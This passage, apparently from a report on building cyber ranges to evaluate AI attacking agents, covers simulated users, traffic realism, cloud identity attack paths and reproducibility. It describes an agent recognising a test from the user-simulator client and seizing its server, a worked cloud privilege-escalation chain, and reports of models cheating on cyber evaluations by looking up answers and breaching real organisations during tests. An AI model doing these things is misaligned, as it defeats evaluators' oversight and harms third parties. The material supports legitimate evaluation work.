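
Simulated users leave sessions and cached credentials that mostly make an intrusion easier, but they also change files, which mostly makes it harder. Email and documents could do either, depending on how well the agent searches them. Normal traffic can hide the attacker and employees can report suspicious activity, but these effects matter only if someone is monitoring the traffic and acting on the reports. Adding users to a range without defenders may therefore help the attacker more than it hinders.

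Employees can also be targets. In his 2025 talk, Ghanem said AISI did not evaluate whether an agent could exploit users inside the network.

### Ways to imitate activity

The simplest technique is to record traffic on a real network and replay it in the range. This gives monitoring software realistic data to sort through, but the machines in the recording don't exist in the range. An agent that notices a busy file server in the traffic and tries to connect will get no answer. Replayed traffic also leaves no sessions or documents on the hosts, and the recording may contain private information.

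Scripted users avoid most of these problems by operating real programs on the range's machines. *PicoDomain* (2020), which describes a small dataset of attacks on a Windows network, says user emulation is often the hardest part of a simulation. Its designers scripted web browsing and file sharing because even small networks need these and attackers can exploit them. In *ACTING* (2026), a platform that links several ranges, the simulated users include ordinary employees who respond to deceptive messages according to their computer skills. Trainers can change the users' behaviour during an exercise. An evaluator comparing two models would have to keep the behaviour the same, or the models would face different tests.

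A script that repeats the same day is easy to recognise, so some designers base the timing and choice of actions on statistics. SOCBED, the test network in *Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments* (2021), bases its users' browsing on published figures about real people. A starting number, or seed, determines the random choices, so other researchers can repeat them. D2U, by Oesch, Bridges and colleagues, uses generative models of user behaviour instead of replaying recorded actions.

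Language models could also play the employees. In an early example, *Simulation réaliste d'utilisateurs pour les systèmes d'information en Cyber Range* (Dey, Costé and colleagues, 2021), text-generating models prepared believable conversations and documents for a whole organisation, while a separate program operated each workstation from outside. A current model could also answer an email that the designers had not foreseen, which would test deception much better than a script that either clicks on a link or doesn't.

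The cost need not be high. Suppose 20 simulated employees each act every five minutes during a 20-hour run, and each action uses 5,000 tokens. That makes 4,800 actions and 24 million tokens, about a third of what GPT-6.2 Astra used in its median successful run on Zero Energy. At the rate AISI paid for DeepSeek V4-Pro, those tokens would cost about 29 cents. A bigger drawback is that the employees would behave differently in every run, adding to the variation already caused by the attacking agent's randomness.

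### How GHOSTS works

GHOSTS is a free program for simulating users, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. *GHOSTS in the Machine* (Updyke, Dobson and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a way to populate military cyber exercises with non-player characters, a video game term for characters that no person controls. Its two main parts are a client on each simulated employee's machine and a central server (Software Engineering Institute, *GHOSTS NPC Framework*).

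Each client follows a timeline, a file that lists what the employee does, when each task starts and how long it lasts. According to Carnegie Mellon University's code repository, the clients can browse the web, create and edit office documents, send and answer email, and run commands. The clients carry out these tasks on the machine itself, so they leave files and log entries there.

The server tracks each client's current and past activity and can send new tasks to a particular client. Designers can group machines and give a whole department one timeline. A component called the Animator gives the characters jobs and personalities that influence what they do.

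An isolated range has no internet for its simulated employees to browse. GHOSTS therefore includes Pandora, a server that infers what a client probably requested, generates it and sends it back. Another server imitates a social media site, where the simulated employees can post and respond to each other.

In the pump firm's range, the designers could give the employee who runs the customer portal a timeline that starts at nine. She reads her email, answers a customer, and connects to the maintenance workstation at ten to check something on the design server. Her open session has an ordinary cause and ends when she goes home. An agent that reaches the workstation at night would have to wait or find another route.

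Designers can also write timelines for careless employees. The industrial test network in *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) uses GHOSTS with five roles, including two victims who will click on a phishing link or start malware without realising it.

GHOSTS also creates problems that matter more with an AI attacker than with a recorded attack. *PicoDomain* warns that automation leaves unwanted traces in the logs, on the machine and in the traffic to the program's controller. A language-model agent that takes over a workstation could find the GHOSTS client, read the timeline and conclude that it is in a test. It might also attack the server. Because the clients can run commands sent by the server, an agent that controlled the server could probably control every employee's machine. The attackers in Balassone and colleagues' experiments took over the defenders'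 management tool in much the same way. Designers can reduce the risk by putting the server on a separate management network, or by operating the workstations from outside, as Dey and colleagues did.

### The Lincoln Laboratory datasets

Researchers learned in the late 1990s that traffic can look reasonable without being a fair test. Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, ran two DARPA-funded evaluations of intrusion detection systems (software that looks for signs of an attack). Real traffic would have raised privacy problems, so the laboratory generated its own and mixed attacks into it. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues) describes traffic like that of a government site with hundreds of users on thousands of hosts, with more than 200 attacks of 58 types over five weeks. It reports low false alarm rates, fewer than ten a day.

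McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, argued that nobody could tell what the false alarm rates from Lincoln Laboratory's evaluations meant. His critique mainly concerns the 1998 evaluation, though he found that many of its problems remained in 1999. All false alarms should come from the background traffic, so their rate depends on how closely that traffic resembles real traffic. Lincoln Laboratory said its traffic was similar to that of Air Force bases, but McHugh found almost no published statistics to support this, apart from the frequency of words and word pairs in emails. He also found no sign that the laboratory had checked whether a detection system would raise similar numbers of false alarms on real and artificial traffic.

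He had reasons to doubt that it would. Real networks carry a lot of odd but harmless traffic from badly written software, some of which looks just like an attack, and the laboratory apparently left it out. The simulated traffic was also very light. On the four days McHugh checked, it averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while a single university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, that building would have produced about ten times as many as the simulated network did on the busiest of those days.

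Most of the simulated hosts were also irrelevant to the attacks. One computer generated all of the simulated base's background traffic, and nearly all the attacks went to a handful of other machines. A participant could have reduced false alarms by ignoring all other hosts, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so. An AI agent could take a similar shortcut on a range where only the hosts on the planted path show signs of use.

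McHugh did not show that the results were wrong. His answer to whether the artificial conditions mattered was "Perhaps and perhaps not", and he thought it was up to the experimenters to show that they didn't, for example with a pilot study. Haines, Rossey and Lippmann report in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations* that Lincoln Laboratory's next testbed, LARIAT, made such evaluations easier to run. That does not answer McHugh's objection unless someone also compares the artificial traffic with real traffic.

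### Measuring realism

Lamp and colleagues made such a comparison for simulated users. They collected connection logs on a university network over three academic terms and trained a classifier for each term to tell people's computers from other devices. The logs record details such as the timing, duration and size of each connection, but not its content. The classifiers were right at least 93.9% of the time.

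The researchers then tested a widely used user simulator from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. They ran it on 14 virtual machines and had the classifiers score each day's activity, where a score above 0.5 meant the activity was probably human. With its default settings, the simulator averaged 0.24 to 0.31, depending on the classifier. It exchanged too little data when real people were busy. Scores from all three classifiers rose when the researchers made each simulated user take an hour's break after a random number of tasks.

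The simulated users' behaviour may not fully explain the low scores. The non-human devices in the training data included printers, thermostats, servers and some virtual machines, while the human ones were all desktops and laptops. The simulator ran on virtual machines with a server version of Linux, so the classifiers may have partly recognised the kind of machine. The method also can't show whether the users' emails make sense or whether their documents contain useful clues. These matter more than connection timing to an agent reading files.

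Evaluators can also measure how often ordinary activity sets off alerts, which is closer to what McHugh wanted. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, researchers ran a network of 37 virtual machines in the Swedish range Crate with no attacker. Their monitoring system checked for events every 30 seconds. For each attack step it could report, the chance of a false alert per check was 1.7% without simulated users and 3.3% with them. Over two hours, that is about four false alerts per step without users and eight with them. Without users, the alerts came from sources such as Windows' own security software and the mail server. The researchers had no matching figures from a real office, so they could not tell whether the simulated users created a realistic amount of noise.

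### What happens to an attack when users are present

No published test seems to have measured how simulated users affect a language-model attacker. The closest is the same Swedish study's main experiment, which consisted of 134 two-hour sessions. The attacker was Lore, an automated tool that combines machine learning with fixed rules. Several automated defenders took turns trying to stop it by shutting down or isolating machines. Simulated employees exchanged emails, opened files and used internal websites, and a simulated administrator sometimes connected to machines remotely.

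The researchers scored damage by the importance of the machines Lore controlled and how long it controlled them. When nobody defended the network, average damage was about 1% lower with the users present than without them, well within the normal variation between sessions.

Users had a much larger effect when there was a defender. Against the version of Lore that headed straight for its target, total harm, which includes Lore's damage and the disruption the defender caused, rose by 80% to 109%, depending on the defender. Most of the increase came from defenders reacting to false alerts, but with two of the three defenders, Lore's own damage also rose, by 59% and 76%. The researchers suggest that Lore had more time to act while the defender dealt with false alerts. Against a version of Lore that explored more widely, total harm rose by only 5% to 14%, perhaps because its scanning already set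 off many of the same alerts.

In an early version of the experiment, the simulated users also interfered directly by restarting machines that the defender had shut down. The researchers removed this ability, although they noted that real employees might do the same.

These results support the idea that background activity gives an attacker cover when someone is watching. They provide much less evidence about whether users help an attacker on an unwatched network. Lore chose from a set list of actions that included none for reading sensitive data, so it could not have made use of an email the way a language-model agent might. Research on such agents has not yet filled the gap. *Autonomous Adversary* notes that its agents left traces that security software commonly looks for, such as attempts to read login secrets from memory, but it leaves to future work the question of how often they would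 be caught.

A direct test could follow the design of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, which compared attacks on the same networks with and without a defender. Here, the evaluator would prepare three versions of one network:

- *Unused:* nobody has ever worked on it.
- *Abandoned:* simulated employees worked on it for a month and then stopped, leaving their files, emails and cached credentials.
- *Live:* it has the same history as the abandoned network, but the employees are still working.

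The same agent would attack each version with the same budget, both with and without monitoring that ends a run when it detects the agent. Comparing the unused and abandoned versions would show the effect of what users leave behind, and comparing the abandoned and live versions would show the effect of their current activity. All three versions would need at least one route that doesn't depend on an open session, or the agent would certainly fail on the unused network. The employees would also need time to log in before each run, and the Swedish researchers waited half an hour after restoring their network.

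This would take many runs. If users raised an agent's success rate from 50% to 70%, an evaluator would need about 93 runs on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At the earlier example's $664 per run, comparing two versions would cost about $123,500. Testing all three versions with and without monitoring would cost about $370,500, more than the example's whole budget for building a range and testing five models on it. Measuring how long the agent takes to obtain its first new login might reduce the number of runs needed, since even failed runs would provide information. The best pair to compare first is probably the unused and live networks without monitoring, because AISI has tested its models on ranges with no defenders and, in Zero Energy's case, no users.

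## Adding cloud services, identity providers and hosted software

A real firm would probably keep its email and many of its files on another company's servers. The imaginary company Zero Energy was fully on-premises, running everything on its own machines, which AISI called "unusual today", as quoted by Help Net Security. Liu and colleagues also list the abuse of cloud permissions among the attacks that their ranges do not cover.

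### What an attacker controls in the cloud

On the pump firm's office network, the attacker had to reach a machine before doing anything with it. In a cloud, customers create servers, open files and change settings by sending requests to the provider's control interface, which is normally reachable from anywhere. Anyone with valid credentials can do whatever those credentials permit, so an attacker's position depends more on permissions than on network location.

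Providers call the system that manages these permissions identity and access management (IAM). Each person or program has an identity, which can temporarily take on a role if the role's trust rule allows it. A role is a further set of permissions. The provider then issues an access token, a string of characters that lets its holder use the role for perhaps an hour. These tokens are unrelated to the tokens of text that a language model reads. Trust rules can also let an identity in one account take on a role in another, even if the accounts belong to different companies.

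An identity provider, such as Microsoft's Entra ID, does a similar job for people. It checks an employee's password and second factor once, then issues an access token that lets the employee use hosted software such as email, file sharing and code storage. An attacker who steals the token may not need the password or second factor until the token expires or someone revokes it.

A test can run on rented cloud servers without testing attacks on the cloud services themselves. A program described by He and colleagues rediscovered 16 known ways of gaining more rights on servers rented from Amazon and DigitalOcean. Those attacks target a server's operating system, so they would work much the same way on a machine in an office.

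Real intrusions can combine both kinds of step. Alger (2026) reports one that the security company Sysdig attributes to a language-model agent. The attacker broke into a data-analysis program, found credentials for Amazon's cloud (AWS) there, and used them to get a login key from the victim's store of secrets. The attacker then used that key to log in to a jump server, and from there reached a database and copied its contents.

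### From a leaked key to the drawings

Suppose the pump firm moves its ordering portal and its drawings to separate accounts at a cloud provider, and a contractor accidentally publishes a monitoring program's key. The attacker can then reach the drawings without breaking into any machine.

| Identity | What it may do | What leads to the next identity |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring key | List the portal account's resources and roles, but open none of them | The reporting role trusts every identity in the account |
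| Reporting role | Read order totals and edit the nightly job | The nightly job runs under the backup role |
| Backup role | Copy orders | The archive role in the research account trusts it |
| Archive role | Read the drawings | None needed |

The hardest step is getting from the reporting role to the backup role, because the reporting role has no permission to take on the backup role. But the reporting role can edit the job, which runs with the backup role's permissions, so the attacker can use those permissions by changing what the job does. To notice this, the attacker has to connect the permission to edit the job with the setting for the role it runs as, which is listed elsewhere.

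Each link existed for an ordinary reason. An employee needed to adjust the nightly report, for example, and the firm once used a single program to back up both accounts. The attacker exploited no software flaw, so security patches would not have stopped the attack, and endpoint protection would have had little to detect. Removing any one of the three links would have blocked this route.

With the monitoring key, an agent can list the names of stores but not open them, and it could still fail by spending its budget trying to open them. On a monitored account, the repeated refusals could also expose the agent.

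### Why ranges leave the cloud out

An evaluator can install Windows Server on an isolated machine but cannot do the same with Amazon's or Microsoft's public cloud. Some providers sell disconnected versions to governments and large companies, but these need dedicated hardware and include only some of the services. Most evaluators would have to test on the live service.

According to Mathur, AISI ran every Zero Energy test with the internet off. Attacking a live cloud account conflicts with that isolation, because the agent has to reach the provider. A private connection can block everything except the provider's control interface, but an agent with enough permissions could use that interface to create a server with internet access or copy data to a stranger's account. Rules set above the account can forbid this, though they may also block routes that a real attacker would have. Hosted software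 raises the same problem. AISI had to notify GitHub, a code-hosting site, about activity there during a cyber test with internet access.

Large cloud providers generally let customers attack their own accounts within limits, but not other customers or the shared infrastructure. This makes it risky to build a cloud range with no planted attack path. On Zero Energy, any route to the objective counted. An agent with the same freedom in a live cloud account might look for a flaw in the provider's login system, which would be an attack on a third party.

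Mistakes can also be expensive. An agent that started 100 servers at $4 an hour each and left them running for 20 hours would add $8,000 to the bill. Spending alerts can arrive hours late, but evaluators can cap the number of servers in advance. Evaluators also have no control over changes to the provider's services, so two models tested six months apart may face different systems even if the evaluator's settings are identical.

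### Real accounts, local imitations and mock identity services

Evaluators have three main ways to add cloud services to a test.

| Option | Fidelity | Isolation | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable account with a real provider | Highest, with real permission checks, logs and delays | Weakest, because the test touches a live service | Often minutes or longer, plus usage charges and a search for leftovers |
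| Local imitation of the provider's interface | Good for common requests, doubtful for unusual services and permission rules | Strong, with no internet needed | Usually seconds, at almost no cost |
| Mock identity service | Good for logins and access tokens, but no cloud storage or servers | Strong, with no internet needed | Seconds to minutes, by restoring a database |

Researchers who study defence already use real cloud accounts. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate incidents, recreates patterns from real attacks in controlled AWS accounts. It launches the attacks from outside, using a Kali Linux machine in a separate AWS account. *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (2026) collected its 534 observations in controlled runs in a dedicated AWS account. An evaluator could use the same kind of setup to test an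 attacking agent.

A script that resets a real cloud account by deleting what the designers created will miss what the agent added, such as new identities, keys or storage. Closing the account removes everything, but AWS keeps closed accounts for 90 days before deleting them permanently. For dozens of runs, evaluators would more likely empty several accounts and reuse them.

Local imitations of cloud services exist mainly to let programmers test software without paying for the real ones. LocalStack, which imitates AWS, has long left permission checks off by default. With those settings, the pump firm's leaked key would give immediate access to the drawings. Even with the checks on, an error in the imitation could allow a route that the real provider would block, or block one that the real provider would allow. Designers should therefore also test the intended solution, and some requests that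 ought to fail, in a real account.

Evaluators can build a mock identity service by running real software with invented users. Keycloak, a free identity provider, issues access tokens under the same open standards as many commercial services. Evaluators could use it to handle logins for a wiki, a mail server and a code store on their own machines. This would reproduce much of the login behaviour of hosted software in an isolated range.

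In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to break into Confluence, a wiki, find credentials there for GitLab, a code store, and read source code in GitLab to find a flaw in another program. No agent solved the task without hints. After taking over the wiki, the agents missed the route to GitLab because they did not search the wiki systematically. An evaluator could observe this kind of failure without connecting the range to any cloud.

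### Deliberately vulnerable cloud environments

CloudGoat, from the security company Rhino Security Labs, is a free collection of practice scenarios for AWS. The program uses Terraform to create resources with planted weaknesses in an account the user supplies, and deletes them afterwards. The player receives starting credentials and a goal. Many scenarios involve a short chain of permissions like the pump firm's. They are useful for testing a harness, but their solutions are as public as GOAD's, and most are much smaller than a company's cloud account. Other projects offer similar environments for Microsoft's and Google's clouds.

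According to *SkyEye* (2025), a paper on finding out what AWS credentials permit, Stratus Red Team creates the conditions for a known attack, carries it out and removes the temporary resources. It works on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud but runs only predefined attacks, so it cannot show whether an agent could plan an intrusion. Evaluators could use it before testing an agent to check that their monitoring works.

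### Tests of AI agents

Wiz, a cloud security company, has published the most systematic scores. Its *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena* describes tests in which agents attempt multi-step attacks on misconfigured cloud environments in AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Kubernetes, a free system for running containers across many machines. A challenge counts as solved if the agent captures the flag in any of three attempts. The agents work in containers without internet access, so the challenges presumably use local stand-ins for the providers' services.

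Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena* lists results for 20 cloud challenges. The table below gives four models' scores with different harnesses.

| Model | Gemini CLI | Claude Code | OpenCode | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 30% | 15% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35% | 35% | 20% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25% | 35% | 30% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The best score, 40%, represents eight solved challenges, each worth five percentage points. Small gaps between models therefore mean little, but the harness made a large difference for Gemini 3 Pro. Wiz's *The AI Offensive Security Benchmark*, a report on the first edition, described autonomous cloud exploitation as "still out of reach". The models in that edition are older than those that solved Zero Energy, and the current list includes neither of the two Astra models.

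Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested a longer attack. Its system, Zealot, has a supervising agent that directs three specialist agents, one each for networks, web applications and cloud permissions. The researchers placed it on a virtual machine in an isolated Google Cloud environment with planted weaknesses and asked it to steal sensitive data from BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large datasets.

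Zealot found a vulnerable web application on a connected network and used it to obtain an access token. The token let it list the datasets but not read the target dataset. Zealot then created new storage and exported the data there. It could not read the copy either, so it granted itself the missing permission. This resembles the pump firm case, in which a right to change something also gave access to data.

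Unit 42 concludes that such attacks need "minimal human guidance", but its researchers had to intervene when agents got stuck, for instance on irrelevant network addresses. The test shows that an agent can complete such an attack chain with some human help, but Unit 42 gives no success rate and does not name the models it used. Its parent company sells protection against these attacks.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* is stronger evidence because nobody had planted the weaknesses. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to attack a staging copy of the institute's research platform on AWS. The copy had the same defences as the live platform but no real data. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access to a virtual machine and tried to reach other people's data or steal credentials.

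The staff asked a coding agent to review the source code, ran an autonomous agent on the live copy, and had a security researcher direct a model and approve each action. The code review was the easiest of the three to start and produced the most reports of serious problems, but many turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit. It also took the most human time, because experienced engineers had to sort through the reports.

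Both methods of attacking the live copy uncovered a previously unknown misconfiguration. Exploiting it took five steps and let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data without those users doing anything. One model found the route for less than £150 in model usage, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on credentials.

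AISI wanted to find and fix problems, so it did not report success rates or rank the models. The exercise covers one platform and starts with insider access. It still shows that models could find a real, unintuitive route through a defended cloud environment, which Wiz's short challenges cannot show.

Kubernetes is easier to test offline because evaluators can run the real software on their own machines. *Dearbhadh* compares models on Kubernetes security using a knowledge quiz and six scenarios in which agents attack vulnerable clusters. GPT-5.5 came first on the quiz but 16th on the attacks, while Claude Opus 4.6 came eighth on the quiz and first on the attacks. Six scenarios are too few for a precise ranking, but the results suggest that knowledge questions don't reliably predict how well an agent will attack.

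*Skyhawk AI Red Team seizes AWS organisation in seconds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a claim by Skyhawk, a security company, that its AI went from a low-privilege role to control of a financial firm's entire AWS organisation. Skyhawk was describing its own product in what it called a simulation, so the claim is weak evidence of what other agents can do.

### How far on-premises results carry over

Both on-premises and in the cloud, an agent has to keep track of credentials, work out where each one is valid and combine small weaknesses into a route to its target. AISI compares the skills needed for its five-step cloud attack to those its ranges test. Many organisations also link Active Directory to a cloud identity provider, so an attacker who controls the domain may be able to continue into the cloud. For those organisations, an agent's success on an on-premises range is directly relevant to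 cloud security, although separate cloud administrator accounts with hardware keys could stop an attacker from moving between the two.

Other skills may carry over less well. On Zero Energy, the agents drew on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography, according to Help Net Security. A cloud provider maintains many of the systems these skills apply to, so the customer's mistakes are more often in permissions and trust rules. An agent can find those mistakes without developing an exploit, which could make some clouds easier to attack than Zero Energy. Central logs and short-lived credentials could make other clouds harder to attack.

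Because of this gap, the Astra models' success does not show that they could take over a well-run cloud account, nor does GPT-5.6 Sol's failure show that a badly configured one would be safe from it. Evaluators could narrow the gap by linking an existing Active Directory range to a self-hosted identity provider and moving the objective to an emulated cloud store. They could then test whether agents that take over the domain also find the route to the store, and repeat a few runs in a disposable cloud account to confirm that the provider's real permission checks allow the same route.

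## Realism against reproducibility

A disposable cloud account has the provider's real permission checks, but the provider may change them before the next test. Many features that make a range more realistic also make its tests harder to reproduce. Evaluators can avoid some of these tradeoffs, but only if they are clear about which kind of realism they need and which kind of reproducibility they would lose.

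### Three meanings of each word

"Reproducible" can describe three different properties of a test:

- *Same start:* every run begins with the network in the same state.
- *Same result:* a second set of runs with the same agent gives the same success rate, within sampling error.
- *Outside repetition:* a team that did not build the range can carry out the test itself.

In the Swedish study of automated defenders, *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, the researchers restored a snapshot before each session so that every session started from the same state, but the results still varied. When the attacker explored widely and nobody defended the network, the standard deviation of total harm was about 7% of the average. With one of the trained defenders it was 74%, even though that defender always made the same choice when it had the same information.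 Outside teams can't repeat the test because the researchers can't share the network or the attack tool.

Realism also has three parts:

- *Software:* the hosts run products, versions and settings that real organisations use.
- *Structure:* the size, segments, accounts and scattered information resemble those of a real organisation.
- *Conditions:* people work and defenders respond during the attack, and the attacker has the resources that a real one would have.

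Zero Energy had realistic software and a fairly realistic structure, but its conditions were much less realistic because it had no users and nobody responded to alerts.

### Where more realism makes a test harder to repeat

| Feature | Realism it adds | Reproducibility it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Live internet | Conditions | Same start and same result, because websites change |
| Adaptive defender | Conditions | Same result, and outside repetition if the defender's model is unavailable |
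| User activity | Conditions | Same result, unless the activity is seeded |
| Current patches | Software | Same start, between one round of tests and the next |
| Secret design | Conditions, because real attackers have no solution to look up | Outside repetition |

Real attackers use the internet to download tools and read documentation. In tests by CAISI, the AI evaluation centre at NIST, agents used the internet most often to install software, but some also looked up the answers. On Cybench, a set of 40 CTF challenges, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge with a solution it had found online, and one in which o3 did. Attempts to cheat in other ways are more common. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI's rates for cyber evaluations ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4,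 with online searches for answers among the methods. CAISI now lets agents in cyber tests install packages and visit a short list of approved sites. Evaluators who want results to stay comparable could go further and store a dated copy of the packages on the range.

An adaptive defender is in effect a second model under test. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* compared two AI defenders on the same enterprise network. With Claude Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker compromised 45% fewer hosts than on the undefended network. With alias2-mini, a smaller model, the attacker compromised 11 of 13 hosts, as many as with no defender. Alias2-mini noticed the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but it failed to replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out.

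The paper presents adaptive defence as a way to keep ranges difficult, because attackers and defenders both improve as models do. But changing defenders make scores from different years hard to compare. If attackers succeed as often in 2027 as in 2026, they may have stopped improving, or the defenders may have kept pace. Evaluators can tell which by keeping one defender unchanged. This is only safe with a model they can store themselves, since a company may withdraw a model it hosts.

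### Where the two do not conflict

Restoring a Windows network from a snapshot before each run doesn't reduce realism, because the snapshot contains the same software as the network. Fixing software versions doesn't reduce it at first either, because a real company also runs particular versions on any given day. SOCBED's seeded users make the same choices in every run without becoming less lifelike.

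Snapshots and random seeds don't make a range fully reproducible. Restoring a snapshot months later can leave certificates expired or clocks out of sync, and either can break logins. A seed fixes what a simulated employee decides to do but not how quickly a busy server responds. Evaluators can check for such problems by running the same scripted attack before each round of tests and looking for steps that used to work but now fail.

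Evaluators often don't record the configuration of a test, although doing so wouldn't make the test less realistic. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It discovered the difference only by reading transcripts that the others had published. The software that Liu and colleagues use to run their ranges also records why each run ended, such as a timeout, a failed login to the model's service or an exhausted budget, so readers can tell an agent's failure from a technical fault.

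### Open and private ranges

Liu and colleagues publish their networks and the software that runs them, so anyone can look for faults or test another model. But publishing a range exposes its solutions, as with GOAD. Restricting an agent's internet access stops it from looking up the solutions during a test, but they can still end up in a later model's training data.

A private range stays fresh for longer, but readers have to trust its owner's account of what it contained. They know about the router fault in Zero Energy because AISI reported it. A less careful evaluator might have missed such a fault, and one with a commercial interest might not have disclosed it. Outsiders can repeat the tests in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* that used MHBench, an open collection of networks, but its most realistic tests used unpublished scenarios from the supplier CYBER RANGES.

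Several solutions lie between the two:

- *Publish the records instead of the range.* The Swedish researchers released the events their monitoring collected, the activity logs of the attacker and the simulated users, and some of their code. Others can check the analysis, though not the network itself.
- *Release the solutions separately.* Jiang and colleagues keep exploit guides and complete records of attacks apart from the materials needed for testing, and release them for research only, under a controlled policy. NIST suggests sharing solutions only on request.
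- *Keep some tasks private.* CAISI uses a version of CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, that combines public tasks with private ones. NIST also suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and holding back the rest.
- *Let auditors in.* Outside experts can inspect a private range and its logs, or run their own agent on it, and publish their conclusions without the design. The NCSC's review of Zero Energy's design was a partial example, since the NCSC is also part of the UK government.

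Held-out variants are probably the most useful of these, because they can reveal contamination as well as prevent it. An evaluator could build two versions of the pump firm's network, publish one and keep the other private. The routes through them would need to be equally difficult but rely on different weaknesses, since changing only the names would not be enough. If models that predate publication did equally well on both versions, but a later model did much better on the published one, the later model had probably learned the published solution.

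Developers can also wait to publish a range until the leading models solve it every time. Secrecy then matters less, and publishing the range would let outsiders check the earlier results.

### Version drift

A network is fully patched only as of a particular date. *Microsoft June 2026 Patch Tuesday* (Ullrich, 2026) reports 204 vulnerabilities in that month's release, 38 of them critical. Only six were in cloud services, which Microsoft fixed without any action by customers. A range frozen in May would lack the other fixes by mid-June, though many would be for products it does not contain.

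AI is probably speeding this up. According to SANS (2026), Microsoft's AI system helped find 16 of the flaws in its May release, and Palo Alto Networks more than doubled its usual number of monthly advisories, mostly because AI models were scanning its code. Mozilla fixed more than five times as many bugs in April as in March, and cited help from Claude Mythos.

An old range can therefore become easier without any change to it. The ComfyUI flaw that one of Liu and colleagues' agents discovered was unknown at the time, so finding it took skill. Once a description is public, a later agent could exploit the same flaw on the same frozen copy by following instructions, and might score higher with less ability.

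Suppose evaluators freeze the pump firm's network in January, and an older model reaches the drawings in 2 of 10 runs. In July, a new model succeeds in 7 of 10 on the frozen copy. The evaluators then install six months of patches on a second copy and test both models there. The older model again succeeds in two runs, but the new one succeeds in only four. Three of the new model's five extra successes seem to have depended on flaws that the patches closed. Ten runs are too few to be sure, so the evaluators would also check the logs for attacks on flaws published after January.

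The July result on the frozen copy is still useful because many companies are six months behind with their patches, but it supports a claim only about those companies. Zero Energy had a milder version of this problem because its patches were slightly outdated.

Updating the range or repairing its scoring makes results harder to compare, because each change creates a new test. ddkang's *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that closing loopholes in that benchmark lowered agents' success rates, so one model's score on the new version is not comparable with another's on the old one.

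### How well results carry over to live networks

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* concludes that multi-host networks are still too small, simple and static to support direct conclusions about large companies. The closest quantitative evidence comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), in which ten professionals and several AI agents looked for vulnerabilities in a live university network with about 8,000 hosts. Each valid finding earned points for its severity and technical difficulty. The researchers also compared some of the agents' scores on Cybench.

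| Agent | Model | Cybench | Points on the live network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 |

ARTEMIS, the researchers' own harness, barely changed GPT-5's score on the Cybench challenges but nearly tripled its points on the live network. With CyAgent, GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench but slightly lower on the network. Cybench therefore predicted the live results poorly, including how the agents ranked. But Cybench is not a range, and a test on several connected hosts might have predicted the live results better.

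One agent in the study, Incalmo, came from research on ranges. *Incalmo* (2025) introduced it together with MHBench, a set of 40 environments, many with 22 to 50 hosts. On the university network, which was at least 160 times as large as any of those, Incalmo found nothing. Lin and colleagues blame its rigid task plan, which stalled during early reconnaissance. The result suggests that a harness suited to one kind of network may fail on another, though Incalmo also received less information than most of the other agents because it accepted only a list of targets.

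The live network contained oddities that a range's designers might not think of. Eight of the ten professionals took over Windows machines through a remote-control web page, but ARTEMIS missed this route because it had trouble with graphical interfaces. ARTEMIS did break into an old server that the professionals had given up on when their browsers could not open its page.

The study has its own gaps in realism, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The samples were too small for firm statistical conclusions, and the models are now old. Nobody can repeat the test on the same network, because the university fixed every vulnerability before publication. Lin and colleagues plan to build runnable copies of the environment. Having the same agents attack both the copy and the original would allow a much better comparison.

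Real intrusions show that some of the ability agents display in ranges carries over to real networks, but they give no success rate. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the policy institute IAPS, discusses an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. An agent did 80% to 90% of the work while people chose the targets and approved its next steps. According to the memo, researchers had previously shown such multi-stage attacks only in ranges. The agent sometimes invented findings, and it relied on gaps such as unpatched systems and default passwords, so the campaign resembled an attack on a weakly defended range.

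Anthropic later reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026). Not all of the runs were attempts to break into a live organisation, so dividing three by 141,006 would not give a success rate.

### Choosing a position and documenting it

1. *Decide what to compare.* To track progress between models, freeze the range. To estimate the current risk to well-maintained networks, update it before each round. To do both, keep a frozen copy and a current one.
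2. *Add only the realism that the claim needs.* A claim about evading defenders needs a defender but perhaps no live internet. For each feature, write down which kind of reproducibility it reduces.
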